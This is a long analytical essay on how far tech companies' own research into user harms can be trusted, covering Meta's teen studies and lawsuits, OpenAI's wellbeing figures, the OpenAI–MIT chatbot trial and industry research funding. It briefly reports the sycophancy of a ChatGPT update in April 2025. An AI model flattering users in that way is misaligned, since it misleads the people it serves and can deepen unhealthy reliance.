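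Even without hiding any studies, a company can try different outcomes, age groups and periods within one set of data and report the combination that looks best. With twenty independent attempts, a favourable result would be almost no evidence against harm, and the chance of harm would stay just under 50%. Attempts on the same data overlap, so the real distortion would be smaller.

Drug research shows how far selective publication can go. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US drug regulator with those published in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It considered another 36 negative or questionable. Journals published three of those as such and 11 in a form that made them look positive, and did not publish the other 22. Turner's team could make this comparison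 only because the regulator had a list of the trials. Outsiders have no such list of the studies that AI companies run on their users.

### What Meta knew about teenagers

AI companies have had only a few years to build a record. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a much longer one, and leaks and lawsuits have made part of it public.

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published findings from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. In one company survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. An internal slide from 2019 stated without qualification that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls.

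Meta, then called Facebook, replied that this figure applied only to girls who already had such problems, and that some of the research involved as few as 40 teenagers. It added that on 11 of 12 subjects, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than hurt.

The company's objection to the method was fair, because asking teenagers what an app does to them shows what they believe, and they may overstate or understate its effects. But its defence relied on results it could have published earlier, and it released the slides only after the newspaper had reported on them. A few months before the leak, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress about research that linked social apps to better mental health. In a later lawsuit, school districts alleged that Meta had also told Congress it could not quantify whether its products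 harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*.

### Project Mercury

The school districts based that allegation largely on Project Mercury, a study that Meta began in 2019. Morris writes in *Allegations against Meta* that the study was meant to find out how the company's apps affected polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and everyday social life. In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in the filings and reported by Carrier Management (2025). The school districts say that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result.

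Some people at Meta attributed the result to a negative "media narrative" about Facebook, which might have led participants to expect to feel better without it. But according to Firstpost, one employee insisted in a message that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee asked whether Meta would look like the cigarette makers that had hidden evidence of harm.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, has since argued that the study was a pilot to find out whether the researchers could overcome these expectations. Legal Reader reports that Stone told critics they could not, "and that is the reason this study did not continue".

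Stone's objection is serious. People know when they have given up Facebook, so there is no equivalent of a placebo. The trial in which Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI assistants has the same problem. The objection is a reason to interpret the result cautiously and design a better study, but it does not explain why Meta kept the result to itself. Meta was also better placed than any university to solve the problem. With participants' general consent, it could have changed the feed for a random half of them without telling them what had changed or when, so that both groups had the same expectations.

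Later research suggests that the pilot was not badly wrong. In 2025, academics working with Meta published two large experiments from before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks reported an emotional state 0.06 standard deviations better than people who left for one week, and the difference for Instagram was 0.04. Both effects are very small, and expectations could still account for some of them. If Meta had published its pilot with that warning, it would probably have given readers accurate and not very alarming information.

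### The claims about virtual reality

In September 2025, the Washington Post reported that four current and former employees had given Congress documents about Meta's virtual reality research. The employees claimed that Meta had tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, a few weeks after Haugen's leak. They described two suggestions for reducing the risk of such research. Researchers could involve a lawyer, so that legal privilege would protect their messages from disclosure in lawsuits, or they could write about their findings more vaguely and avoid words like "illegal".

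One of the four, former researcher Jason Sattizahn, described an interview in which a German teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager ordered the recording deleted.

Meta replied that its critics had combined a few examples to tell a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including work on young people's safety. It added that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

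Meta's account and the employees' account could both be largely true. A company can approve 180 studies and still steer them away from awkward questions, and the number approved doesn't show how many it published. The alleged advice about lawyers and wording is more revealing than the deleted recording, because Meta has a plausible legal explanation for the deletion. If the employees described that advice correctly, Meta responded to a leak of its research partly by making later research harder to find.

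### The verdicts and the settlement

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to KGM, a 20-year-old woman who says she became addicted to social media as a child. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jurors awarded $3 million in damages, recommended another $3 million as punishment, and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta. KGM's lawyers had shown them internal documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives discussed how to attract and keep children and teenagers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

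The verdict is weak evidence that social media harms teenagers in general. The jurors had to decide only whether negligence was a substantial factor in one person's troubles. Nine of the twelve had to agree, and two consistently dissented. Meta blamed KGM's turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube produced data showing she had watched its short videos for an average of about a minute a day.

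The verdict matters more for whether to trust a company's account of itself. After seeing documents that no academic could have obtained, the jurors concluded that Meta and Google knew their platforms were dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and failed to give adequate warning. The verdict may still be overturned. The trial judge refused to throw it out in June, but Meta appealed in July and Google planned to follow, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Meta maintains that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app.

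A New Mexico jury found against Meta and set a penalty of $375 million. Later, in August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the settlement, says the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they obtained through discovery.

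Documents from lawsuits also need careful reading, because lawyers, like companies, choose what to show. In the earlier example, a harmless product that a company studies five times has a 67% chance of producing at least one study that wrongly finds harm. If a lawyer can search all five studies and presents only one that found harm, a reader's estimate of the chance that the product is harmful should rise from 50% to about 60%. The same finding from a single study that nobody had selected would raise it to 80%. Meta's complaint about stitched examples therefore has some merit, but Meta can address the problem by publishing the rest of its research, which its critics usually can't do.

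### Disputes over research at OpenAI

The evidence about OpenAI is much thinner. Tom Cunningham, a researcher on its economics team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" of the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation. At least one other team member had also left. WIRED's anonymous sources said OpenAI had grown wary of publishing work on lost jobs and preferred results such as AI reportedly saving its users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

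After the departure, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI was releasing AI as well as studying it, and that people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

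None of this identifies a finished study that OpenAI refused to publish, and the dispute was about jobs, not users' emotional lives. OpenAI's reporting structure is a more concrete cause for concern. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom it describes as an expert in damage control. Researchers in that position can tell which findings will be welcome without being told.

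Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, made a milder complaint when he left in October 2024. He wrote that so many people now reviewed the company's publications, from so many angles, that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. The same may happen in most large companies, with each reviewer removing a little and nobody deciding to suppress anything.

Steven Adler's criticism more directly concerns the emotional effects of chatbots. He worked at OpenAI for four years and led its product safety team in 2021. On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems associated with ChatGPT and would soon allow erotica for verified adults. Later that month, OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent. Adler responded in the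 New York Times by telling the company to "prove it." Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* that Adler called the estimates a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI had given no figures for earlier months.

The objection is a good one, because Altman had claimed an improvement and a single month's figure cannot show one. In *Moral hazard*, DT Next's syndicated version of the essay, Adler proposes regular reports on mental health, perhaps every quarter. YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety problems. Adler also points out that testing the April 2025 update for sycophancy would have cost less than $10 in computing, so expense does not explain why OpenAI had not done it.

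OpenAI has replied to such criticism in general terms. In Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a spokesperson said that experts guide the company's work and that it trains its models to recognise distress and steer people towards real-world support. OpenAI has also published better test scores for newer models, but these do not show the trend that Adler asked for. It has warned that its later estimates may not be comparable with earlier ones, but it could address this by running its latest classifier on a sample of older conversations and publishing both figures.

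OpenAI appointed an eight-member expert council to advise it on wellbeing. One member told the Pulitzer Center's reporters anonymously that even the council did not know how the company had arrived at its figure for psychosis and mania. The same person said that the council had opposed the erotica plan and that OpenAI had at first decided to go ahead anyway. OpenAI later shelved the plan, citing higher priorities.

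### Reasons to believe companies anyway

One reason for companies to be honest is that outsiders can check some of their claims. If OpenAI had falsely claimed that its newer models respond better to delusions, Transluce's simulated conversations would probably have exposed it. A company's concern for its reputation is therefore a fairly good reason to believe its claims about a model's replies, which anyone with access can test. It is a much weaker reason to believe its claims about how many users are in distress, because only the company can count them.

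The law also punishes false reassurance. The states sued Meta partly under California's laws on false advertising and unfair competition, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. In a statement carried by News From The States, Washington DC's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, accused Meta of calling its products safe when its own research had confirmed the opposite. A company takes a serious risk if it publishes a reassuring claim that its own research contradicts. Liability probably makes companies' public statements more accurate but less frequent.

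Many corporate researchers come from universities and want their former colleagues' respect. Meta's staff argued with one another about Project Mercury, and Haugen, Sattizahn, Cunningham and Adler all made some sacrifice to speak up. Much of what the public knows about withheld research comes from people like them. Their conduct is reassuring, but when the public has to rely on resignations and leaks, the evidence will usually come late.

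Companies have also published results that reflect badly on them. In 2017, Facebook's researchers acknowledged that people who scroll passively through social media tend to feel worse afterwards. Anthropic published evidence that users prefer conversations with more potential to disempower them. OpenAI explained in detail how it had missed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update, and later published figures that led to months of alarming headlines. Unfavorable results deserve more trust than favorable ones, because a company that selects which results to publish has no obvious reason to choose a damaging one.

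These examples are also of limited value because most came with a remedy, or at least a comforting explanation. Facebook's researchers added that people tend to feel better when they use social media to interact with others, and OpenAI released its figures together with news of large improvements. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update came after users had noticed the problem. It is much easier for a company to admit to a harm that it has fixed, or that everyone knows about, than to one that is neither fixed nor widely known.

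### The danger of teaching companies not to look

If bad findings lead to leaks, lawsuits and billion-dollar settlements, a sensible company might stop researching the harms of its products. It would then have no unhappy researchers and no damaging memos to hand over in discovery. Meta did far more research on teenagers than many of its competitors, and that research became some of the strongest evidence against it.

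The reaction to a Facebook experiment in 2014 supports this objection. Facebook's researchers and academic colleagues had slightly changed the emotional content of 689,003 people's news feeds for a week. The effect on what people wrote was tiny, but when the study was published, the public was furious that Facebook had experimented on users without asking them. The anger was understandable, but Facebook constantly changed people's feeds for commercial reasons, and few people had complained about that. Other companies could easily have concluded that it was safer to run such experiments and not publish them. The later claims about virtual reality research suggest that Meta drew a similar conclusion from Haugen's leak.

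The objection is weaker as a defence of secrecy. Ignorance does not fully protect a company from lawsuits, since American law holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. In the asbestos case *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that this includes a duty to test their products. A chatbot company that never studied emotional reliance would find it hard to claim it could not have foreseen the harm after years of public warnings about social media. Schwalb's complaint was also about the gap between what Meta knew and what it told people, which a company avoids if it publishes a worrying result and acts on it.

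Lawmakers could make company research confidential in court, as the United States does with some of the safety reports hospitals make about their own mistakes. More companies might then investigate. But the public would have learned far less about Meta under such a rule, and companies could use it to keep findings out of court even if they never meant to act on them. It would be better to require every large chatbot company to measure the same few harms. No company would then be at a disadvantage for investigating, and it would be easy to notice if one failed to report.

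For now, AI companies have to decide for themselves what to learn from Meta's experience. Jennifer King, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers should take Meta's settlement as a warning not to expect five to seven years to work out how to protect children. A company could respond by studying its teenage users sooner or by putting less in writing.

### What makes a self-report credible

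An honest study can look identical to one that a company published because it liked the results. To tell them apart, readers need to know what the company decided before it saw the results.

With pre-registration, researchers publish their questions and analysis plan before they know the results, so they can't quietly switch to a more flattering outcome. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart trials funded by the US government. They found a significant benefit reported in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers did not have to declare their main outcome in advance, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed over that period, but the drop is striking, especially since most of these researchers had no product to sell.

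An AI company that registers a study could look at the usage data it already holds before writing its plan. It can rule this out by registering studies of data that do not exist yet, such as the next three months of conversations or the first weeks of a new model's use.

Pre-registering one study does little good if the company runs four others in private, so it also needs to commit to publishing a whole class of results, whatever they turn out to be. A company couldn't write up every A/B test, but it could promise to publish all randomised tests that measure loneliness, sleep or emotional reliance. Adler's quarterly reports would work in much the same way. If a company has promised figures every three months and then misses a quarter, everyone can see the gap and treat it as bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires.

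Releasing the methods lets outsiders judge what a result means. For a survey, the methods include the exact questions and how the company chose the participants. For a count of distressed users, they include the missing error rates and how the company counted the users. If OpenAI published the error rates and counting method for its figure on psychosis and mania, its wellbeing council would no longer have to guess where the number came from. A company might fairly withhold details that would help people evade its safeguards, but error rates would be very little help for that.

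None of these steps can rule out a mistake or a lie in data that only the company has seen. That requires someone outside the company to examine the evidence, as the nonprofit evaluator METR did in 2026 when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta who testified against it, argues that outsiders should measure the harm to young people directly instead of relying on what Meta reports.

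The Meta settlement provides for some outside checking of the company's findings. An independent auditor will have access to staff, raw data and internal messages, and can report concerns directly to the states. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. If so, the states may learn that one of Meta's figures is wrong while parents continue to rely on it.

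## Studies run jointly by companies and universities

A company that wants outsiders to believe its research can invite academics to take part. In return, the academics get data they could not collect themselves. The best-known example for chatbots is a pair of studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released on 21 March 2025. One examined how people were already using ChatGPT, and the other was a randomised trial in which almost a thousand people used it daily for four weeks.

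Two 2025 papers from OpenAI and MIT share the same eleven authors, four from OpenAI and seven from MIT. OpenAI's staff led *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which analyses ChatGPT usage data and summarises a trial run by MIT's team. MIT's team led the full report on the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI removed personal details from the participants' conversations before MIT received them.

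### What OpenAI found in its usage data

OpenAI built 25 classifiers that used a language model to look for signs of emotional engagement. Five labelled whole conversations, for example as suggesting loneliness or possible dependence. If one of these flagged a conversation, narrower classifiers looked for details, such as a user expressing affection or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name.

Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, producing about 36 million labels. Nobody read the conversations. In their joint announcement, OpenAI and MIT gave the scale as "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions". That number seems to count labels, so readers could easily have thought the study was more than ten times its actual size.

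The analysis focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because the researchers expected speech to encourage emotional use. In a preliminary sample of about 399,000 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice chats three to ten times as often as text chats. OpenAI then built a group of heavy users by adding anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on a given day, and compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

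A pop-up survey received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users gave similar answers to other respondents but were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, so it missed some of the voice users OpenAI most wanted to hear from.

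The most useful result came from about 6,000 heavy users whom OpenAI followed over three months, because it showed differences between people that an average across all users would have almost entirely hidden. For most classifiers, most of these users showed the sign being measured in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Most people's habits barely changed during the study, though a few became more emotionally engaged and a few less.

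This is good evidence that emotional use is concentrated in a small group, but it does not show how ChatGPT affected them. OpenAI could not tell whether someone had become more attached because of the chatbot's manner or because of something else in their life, such as a divorce. The classifiers covered only English, and OpenAI had checked them against only a small set of internal examples. Their results did agree with the survey for the about 400 people in both datasets. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotional engagement in their chats.

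### The four-week trial

For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people in the United States and offered them $100 to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. A third had text only, a third had a voice with an engaging personality, and a third had a more distant, professional voice. Within each group, some people received a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory, some received an impersonal one, such as budgeting, and some could talk about anything.

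The 981 people who finished the trial exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. After a pilot with about 100 people, the researchers had registered their questions in advance. They asked whether the type of chatbot or conversation affected loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, all measured by questionnaire. They took the starting scores for emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the trial would have missed any dependence that developed in the first few days.

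The March 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported some advantages for voice over text. After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either of the two voices were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who used text. These advantages faded among heavy users. The revised version reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

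The revised conclusion is safer, because the time people spend with a chatbot may depend on which version they get. If an engaging voice tempts ordinary users to talk for twenty minutes instead of five, comparing the twenty-minute users in each group means comparing these ordinary people with text users who were keen or lonely enough to type for twenty minutes anyway. Voice would then seem better than text at reducing loneliness, even if it had no effect.

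Finding "no significant effect" doesn't show that a chatbot's design makes no difference. With about 327 people in each of the voice and text groups, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.15 after allowing for people's starting scores. Zhao and colleagues found an effect on loneliness of only 0.1 when people gave up AI. Also, 61% of the trial's recruits did not finish. If lonely people gave up on the dull voice but stayed with the engaging one, the groups would no longer have been comparable by the end.

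The trial's biggest weakness is that it had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less, and nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. If all nine versions had made people lonelier by the same amount, comparing them would have shown no effect. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without AI if they ran the trial again.

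### Heavy users and loneliness

The trial is best known for finding that the participants who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. But these participants chose to use it heavily, so the finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised experiment.

The correlation between time spent with ChatGPT and the change in socialising was also modest, at −0.22, which means that differences in use account for about 5% of the variation. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more. The link between heavy use and socialising less remained when the researchers took those starting levels into account. But an event during the study, such as a partner moving out in the second week, might well lead someone to chat more and see fewer people without either causing the other.

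Cathy Fang, the lead author at MIT, warned in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* against concluding that more use necessarily harms people. Two months later, Fang told AI Frontiers, for *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), that follow-up studies should find out whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or results from it. Fang wanted those studies to include a group that did not use AI and to look at people who were already severely lonely or depressed.

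A later trial by Zhao and colleagues provided the comparison that the joint trial lacked. People who reported spending more time with AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up, though people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. The opposite pattern would be more likely if long daily sessions were the main cause of loneliness. A year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries suggests that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that lonely people may seek companionship from chatbots and then become lonelier.

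OpenAI and MIT released their two joint papers without peer review. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing*, lists both as 2025 papers without naming a journal.

### Why the trial could not detect rare harms

A trial of 981 people sounds large, and for loneliness it is a respectable size. It is far too small for rare harms. Suppose that a chatbot caused a harm in 0.15% of people, which matches OpenAI's later figure for weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The expected number of cases in the trial would be:

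981 × 0.0015 ≈ 1.5

So the researchers would probably see one or two cases, and they might easily see none. The chance that all 981 people would escape the harm is:

(1 − 0.0015)^981 ≈ 0.23, or 23%

Seeing no cases among the 981 participants would not be very reassuring either. Under the statistical "rule of three", if nobody in a group of *n* people suffers a harm, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. For 981 people, this rules out only rates above about 0.3%. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.3% of them is 2.4 million people.

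If one or two cases occurred, the researchers could not say whether the chatbot was responsible, because some people become suicidal in any month. Suppose 0.15% of people would suffer a crisis during the study anyway, and a chatbot doubles this to 0.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, a trial would need about 15,600 people with the chatbot and as many without it. If only 39% of recruits finished, as in the MIT trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 81,000 people. Paying $100 to each person who finished would cost about $3.1 million.

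OpenAI has the money and more than enough users for such a trial. The ethics are harder, since researchers can't expose people to something they expect to drive some of them to suicide. They could instead give a random half of the participants an extra safeguard and see whether fewer of them came to harm than in the other half. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and agree to take part. That seems right, especially after the anger in 2014 over Facebook's experiment, but requiring consent would slow the trial and leave out many of the people most at risk.

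### Facebook's first attempt to share data

Academics had already learned from Facebook how hard it can be to work with technology companies. In 2018, the political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nate Persily founded Social Science One to arrange partnerships between companies and universities. Facebook promised to provide data on the links people shared, and outside foundations offered to pay for the research. The project then stalled, mostly over how to protect users' privacy, and by August 2019 the foundations were threatening to pull out.

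Facebook finally released the main dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million links, and Facebook added random noise to the counts so that nobody could identify individual users. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users because it could not work out their political leanings. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published.

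By then, academics had been using the data for a year and a half. The mistake seems to have been honest, and Facebook apologised for it. But researchers who receive a prepared file can do everything correctly and still get the wrong answer. An outsider found this fault only because Facebook happened to publish other numbers to compare with the data.

### "Independence by permission"

Facebook tried a different arrangement for the 2020 US election. King and Persily recommended two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who assembled a team of 17, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. The team worked with the company's researchers on experiments that changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram or paid them to stay off the platforms. The same project produced the later findings on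 how people felt after leaving the platforms for six weeks.

The academics tried to protect their independence. Facebook, now Meta, paid for the research, but they accepted no money from the company, a condition that Tucker described to the Bloomberg reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) as crucial. They could publish whatever they found, and they let another academic, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watch the project from the inside. He observed about 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people on both sides, and read drafts, emails and the project's governing documents.

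In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Michael Wagner told Hendrix that the partnership's studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that nobody should use the project as a model, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta. The academics had the final say on study design, methods and interpretation, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them invent new features to test. They never had the raw data on individual users, though they could check the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's staff ran it.

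Former Meta employees told Michael Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one incident that fits this description, an academic team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all, and explained that another team on the project had a different kind. This may have been a simple misunderstanding, but the academics could not ask for the other data because they did not know it existed.

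Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers expected the experiments with people's feeds to show small effects and recommended finishing those papers before the others. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes Michael Wagner's suspicion that this could make the first big headlines favourable to the company. But he also gave Hendrix an innocent reason for the order, that experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. The academics agreed to the order, as most researchers probably would have.

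The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) as further evidence that the key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation or meaningfully change political attitudes. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected. *Science* disputed Clegg's reading, and Michael Wagner thought the journal was right. The word "alone" makes part of the claim almost impossible to disprove, since few critics believe that Facebook is the only cause of polarisation. The academics controlled the content of their papers but had much less control over what the public heard about them.

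### An algorithm that changed during the experiment

One of the 2023 papers compared people who kept Facebook's normal feed with people who saw the newest posts first. According to NYU, the finding that Facebook's algorithms were not major drivers of misinformation during the election was somewhat surprising after almost a decade of evidence to the contrary.

In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues offered an explanation in *Science*. Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm to limit unreliable news around the election, while the experiment was running. The researchers estimated that these changes cut the share of such news in people's feeds by about a quarter. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that was showing less unreliable news than usual.

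The academics, led on that paper by Andrew Guess, replied that they had warned readers a different algorithm might have produced different results. Meta had said publicly in 2020 that it was taking emergency steps around the election, but researchers cannot tell from a general announcement which changes affected the people in an experiment, or on which days. Tech Policy Press complained that the public still knows very little about those measures, and that Meta set up no similar partnership for the 2024 election.

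The paper probably gave an accurate account of Facebook in those weeks, and its authors had acknowledged the limitation. But many readers wanted to know what Facebook's algorithm normally does, which the experiment could not show. Munger, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, goes further and argues that platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat such studies. This may be a bigger problem for chatbots. A month after OpenAI and MIT published their trial, OpenAI's sycophantic update changed how ChatGPT talked to people, and the trial could not show how they would respond to that version.

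### OpenAI's terms for economists

In June 2026, OpenAI invited outside academics to work with its data through a new programme, the Economic Research Exchange. The programme is about economics rather than emotional harm, and its suggested topics include jobs, small businesses, education and market competition. The topic closest to users' wellbeing is how AI affects households, including their use of time and care for relatives. Still, the terms that OpenAI (2026) published show in detail what the company is prepared to offer outsiders.

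Each project receives $25,000 for the lead researchers and $7,500 a month for an assistant, so a six-month project would receive $70,000 and a year-long one $115,000. Researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement get data on how people use OpenAI's products. OpenAI says it will not share conversation data under any circumstances.

| Step | Who controls it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Mostly OpenAI | Researchers propose a question, but OpenAI favours its own team's priorities |
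| Choice of projects | OpenAI | It judges proposals on relevance, rigour, feasibility and fit with the programme |
| Money | OpenAI | The grant and the monthly payments |
| Data | OpenAI | Only data it has approved, under a confidentiality agreement, with no conversations |
| Study design | Researchers | Independent, within the limits of the approved data |
| Analysis | Researchers | They or their assistant must do the work, but they share interim findings with OpenAI |
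| Publication | Shared | Researchers coordinate with OpenAI through its review process |

The arrangement for analysis is better than the one Meta offered, because the academics or their assistants work with the data themselves instead of watching company staff do it. It also gives them more than a grant without data would. The ban on sharing conversations is reasonable for privacy, and secure data systems might one day make it less restrictive. The ban may not matter much for economics, since a researcher can learn a lot from how often accountants use ChatGPT. A study of emotional reliance under the same terms could count late-night sessions but could not examine what ChatGPT had said in them.

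OpenAI's published terms are weakest on publication. OpenAI says it will review findings for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are fairly easy to define, but a company could use the last to ask for almost any change to an unwelcome result. The terms set no deadline for the review and do not say what happens if the two sides disagree. They are preliminary, so the contracts that researchers sign may be clearer. The academics on the 2020 election team had a stronger position, because Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds but could not stop them from publishing a result it disliked.

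The programme also does not require every project to produce a public paper. Researchers must produce at least one written output, which can be a memo. A project could therefore meet all of OpenAI's requirements even if its findings were never shared outside the company. OpenAI could largely solve this by publishing a list of accepted projects and promising that researchers may publish after a fixed period, even if the company disagrees with them.

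## Grants from AI companies to outside researchers

OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange gives academics data as well as money. The company's grants for research on mental health and young people offer only money, so recipients must find their own participants and gather their own data. This gives OpenAI fewer chances to interfere once a study has begun. But a company that funds research still chooses which studies to support, and that choice can change what the public learns even if no one censors a paper.

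### How money shapes research without censorship

A funder first influences research by choosing the questions. If a chatbot company invites research on how to word replies to grieving users, good researchers may give honest and useful answers, but they won't find out whether grieving people would do better without the chatbot.

A company's choice of which researchers to fund can distort a field even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose that 20 research groups each publish one study a year on whether a chatbot harms people. Ten groups run short laboratory experiments, which find harm 20% of the time. The other ten follow users for a year and find harm 60% of the time. In total, eight of the 20 studies find harm, or 40%. A company then funds the groups that run short experiments, perhaps because they work quickly, and each of them now publishes three studies a year. Now 12 of the 40 studies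 published each year find harm, or 30%, so the chatbot will look safer to anyone who counts the studies.

Something similar may have happened in research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the articles disclosed such a tie. Just 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the support, measured in years.

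Articles with industry ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation, and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms. This pattern would be expected if companies preferred to fund research on users' mistakes instead of their own designs. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the money had changed researchers' interests or had gone to people whose interests already suited the companies. They also found no imbalance in research on mental health, the subject closest to the emotional effects of chatbots.

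Researchers who hope for a second grant have a reason to soften how they report the results of the first, and may do so without noticing. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the psychologist Sunita Sah said that doctors tend to think industry money influences other doctors but not themselves. Disclosing the money is of limited help, since Sah has found that readers often ignore a disclosure or have little idea how much to discount the advice that comes with it.

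Contract terms on publication give a funder more direct power. The cardiologist Rita Redberg told the same workshop about a researcher who found that a cheap generic thyroid drug was equivalent to the branded version, Synthroid. A journal was about to publish the paper, but it had to be pulled because the contract gave the company sponsoring the study final approval. The paper eventually came out. The University of California now bans contracts that let a funder control publication, but not all universities do.

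### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI has promised up to $9 million through three programmes since December 2025.

| | Mental health | Teenagers | Children's safety network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Total | Up to $2 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| Largest grant | $100,000 | $1 million | Not stated |
| Who chooses the projects | A panel inside OpenAI | A panel inside OpenAI | Not stated |
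| Publication | No rule stated | Encouraged but not required | Promised, including negative results |

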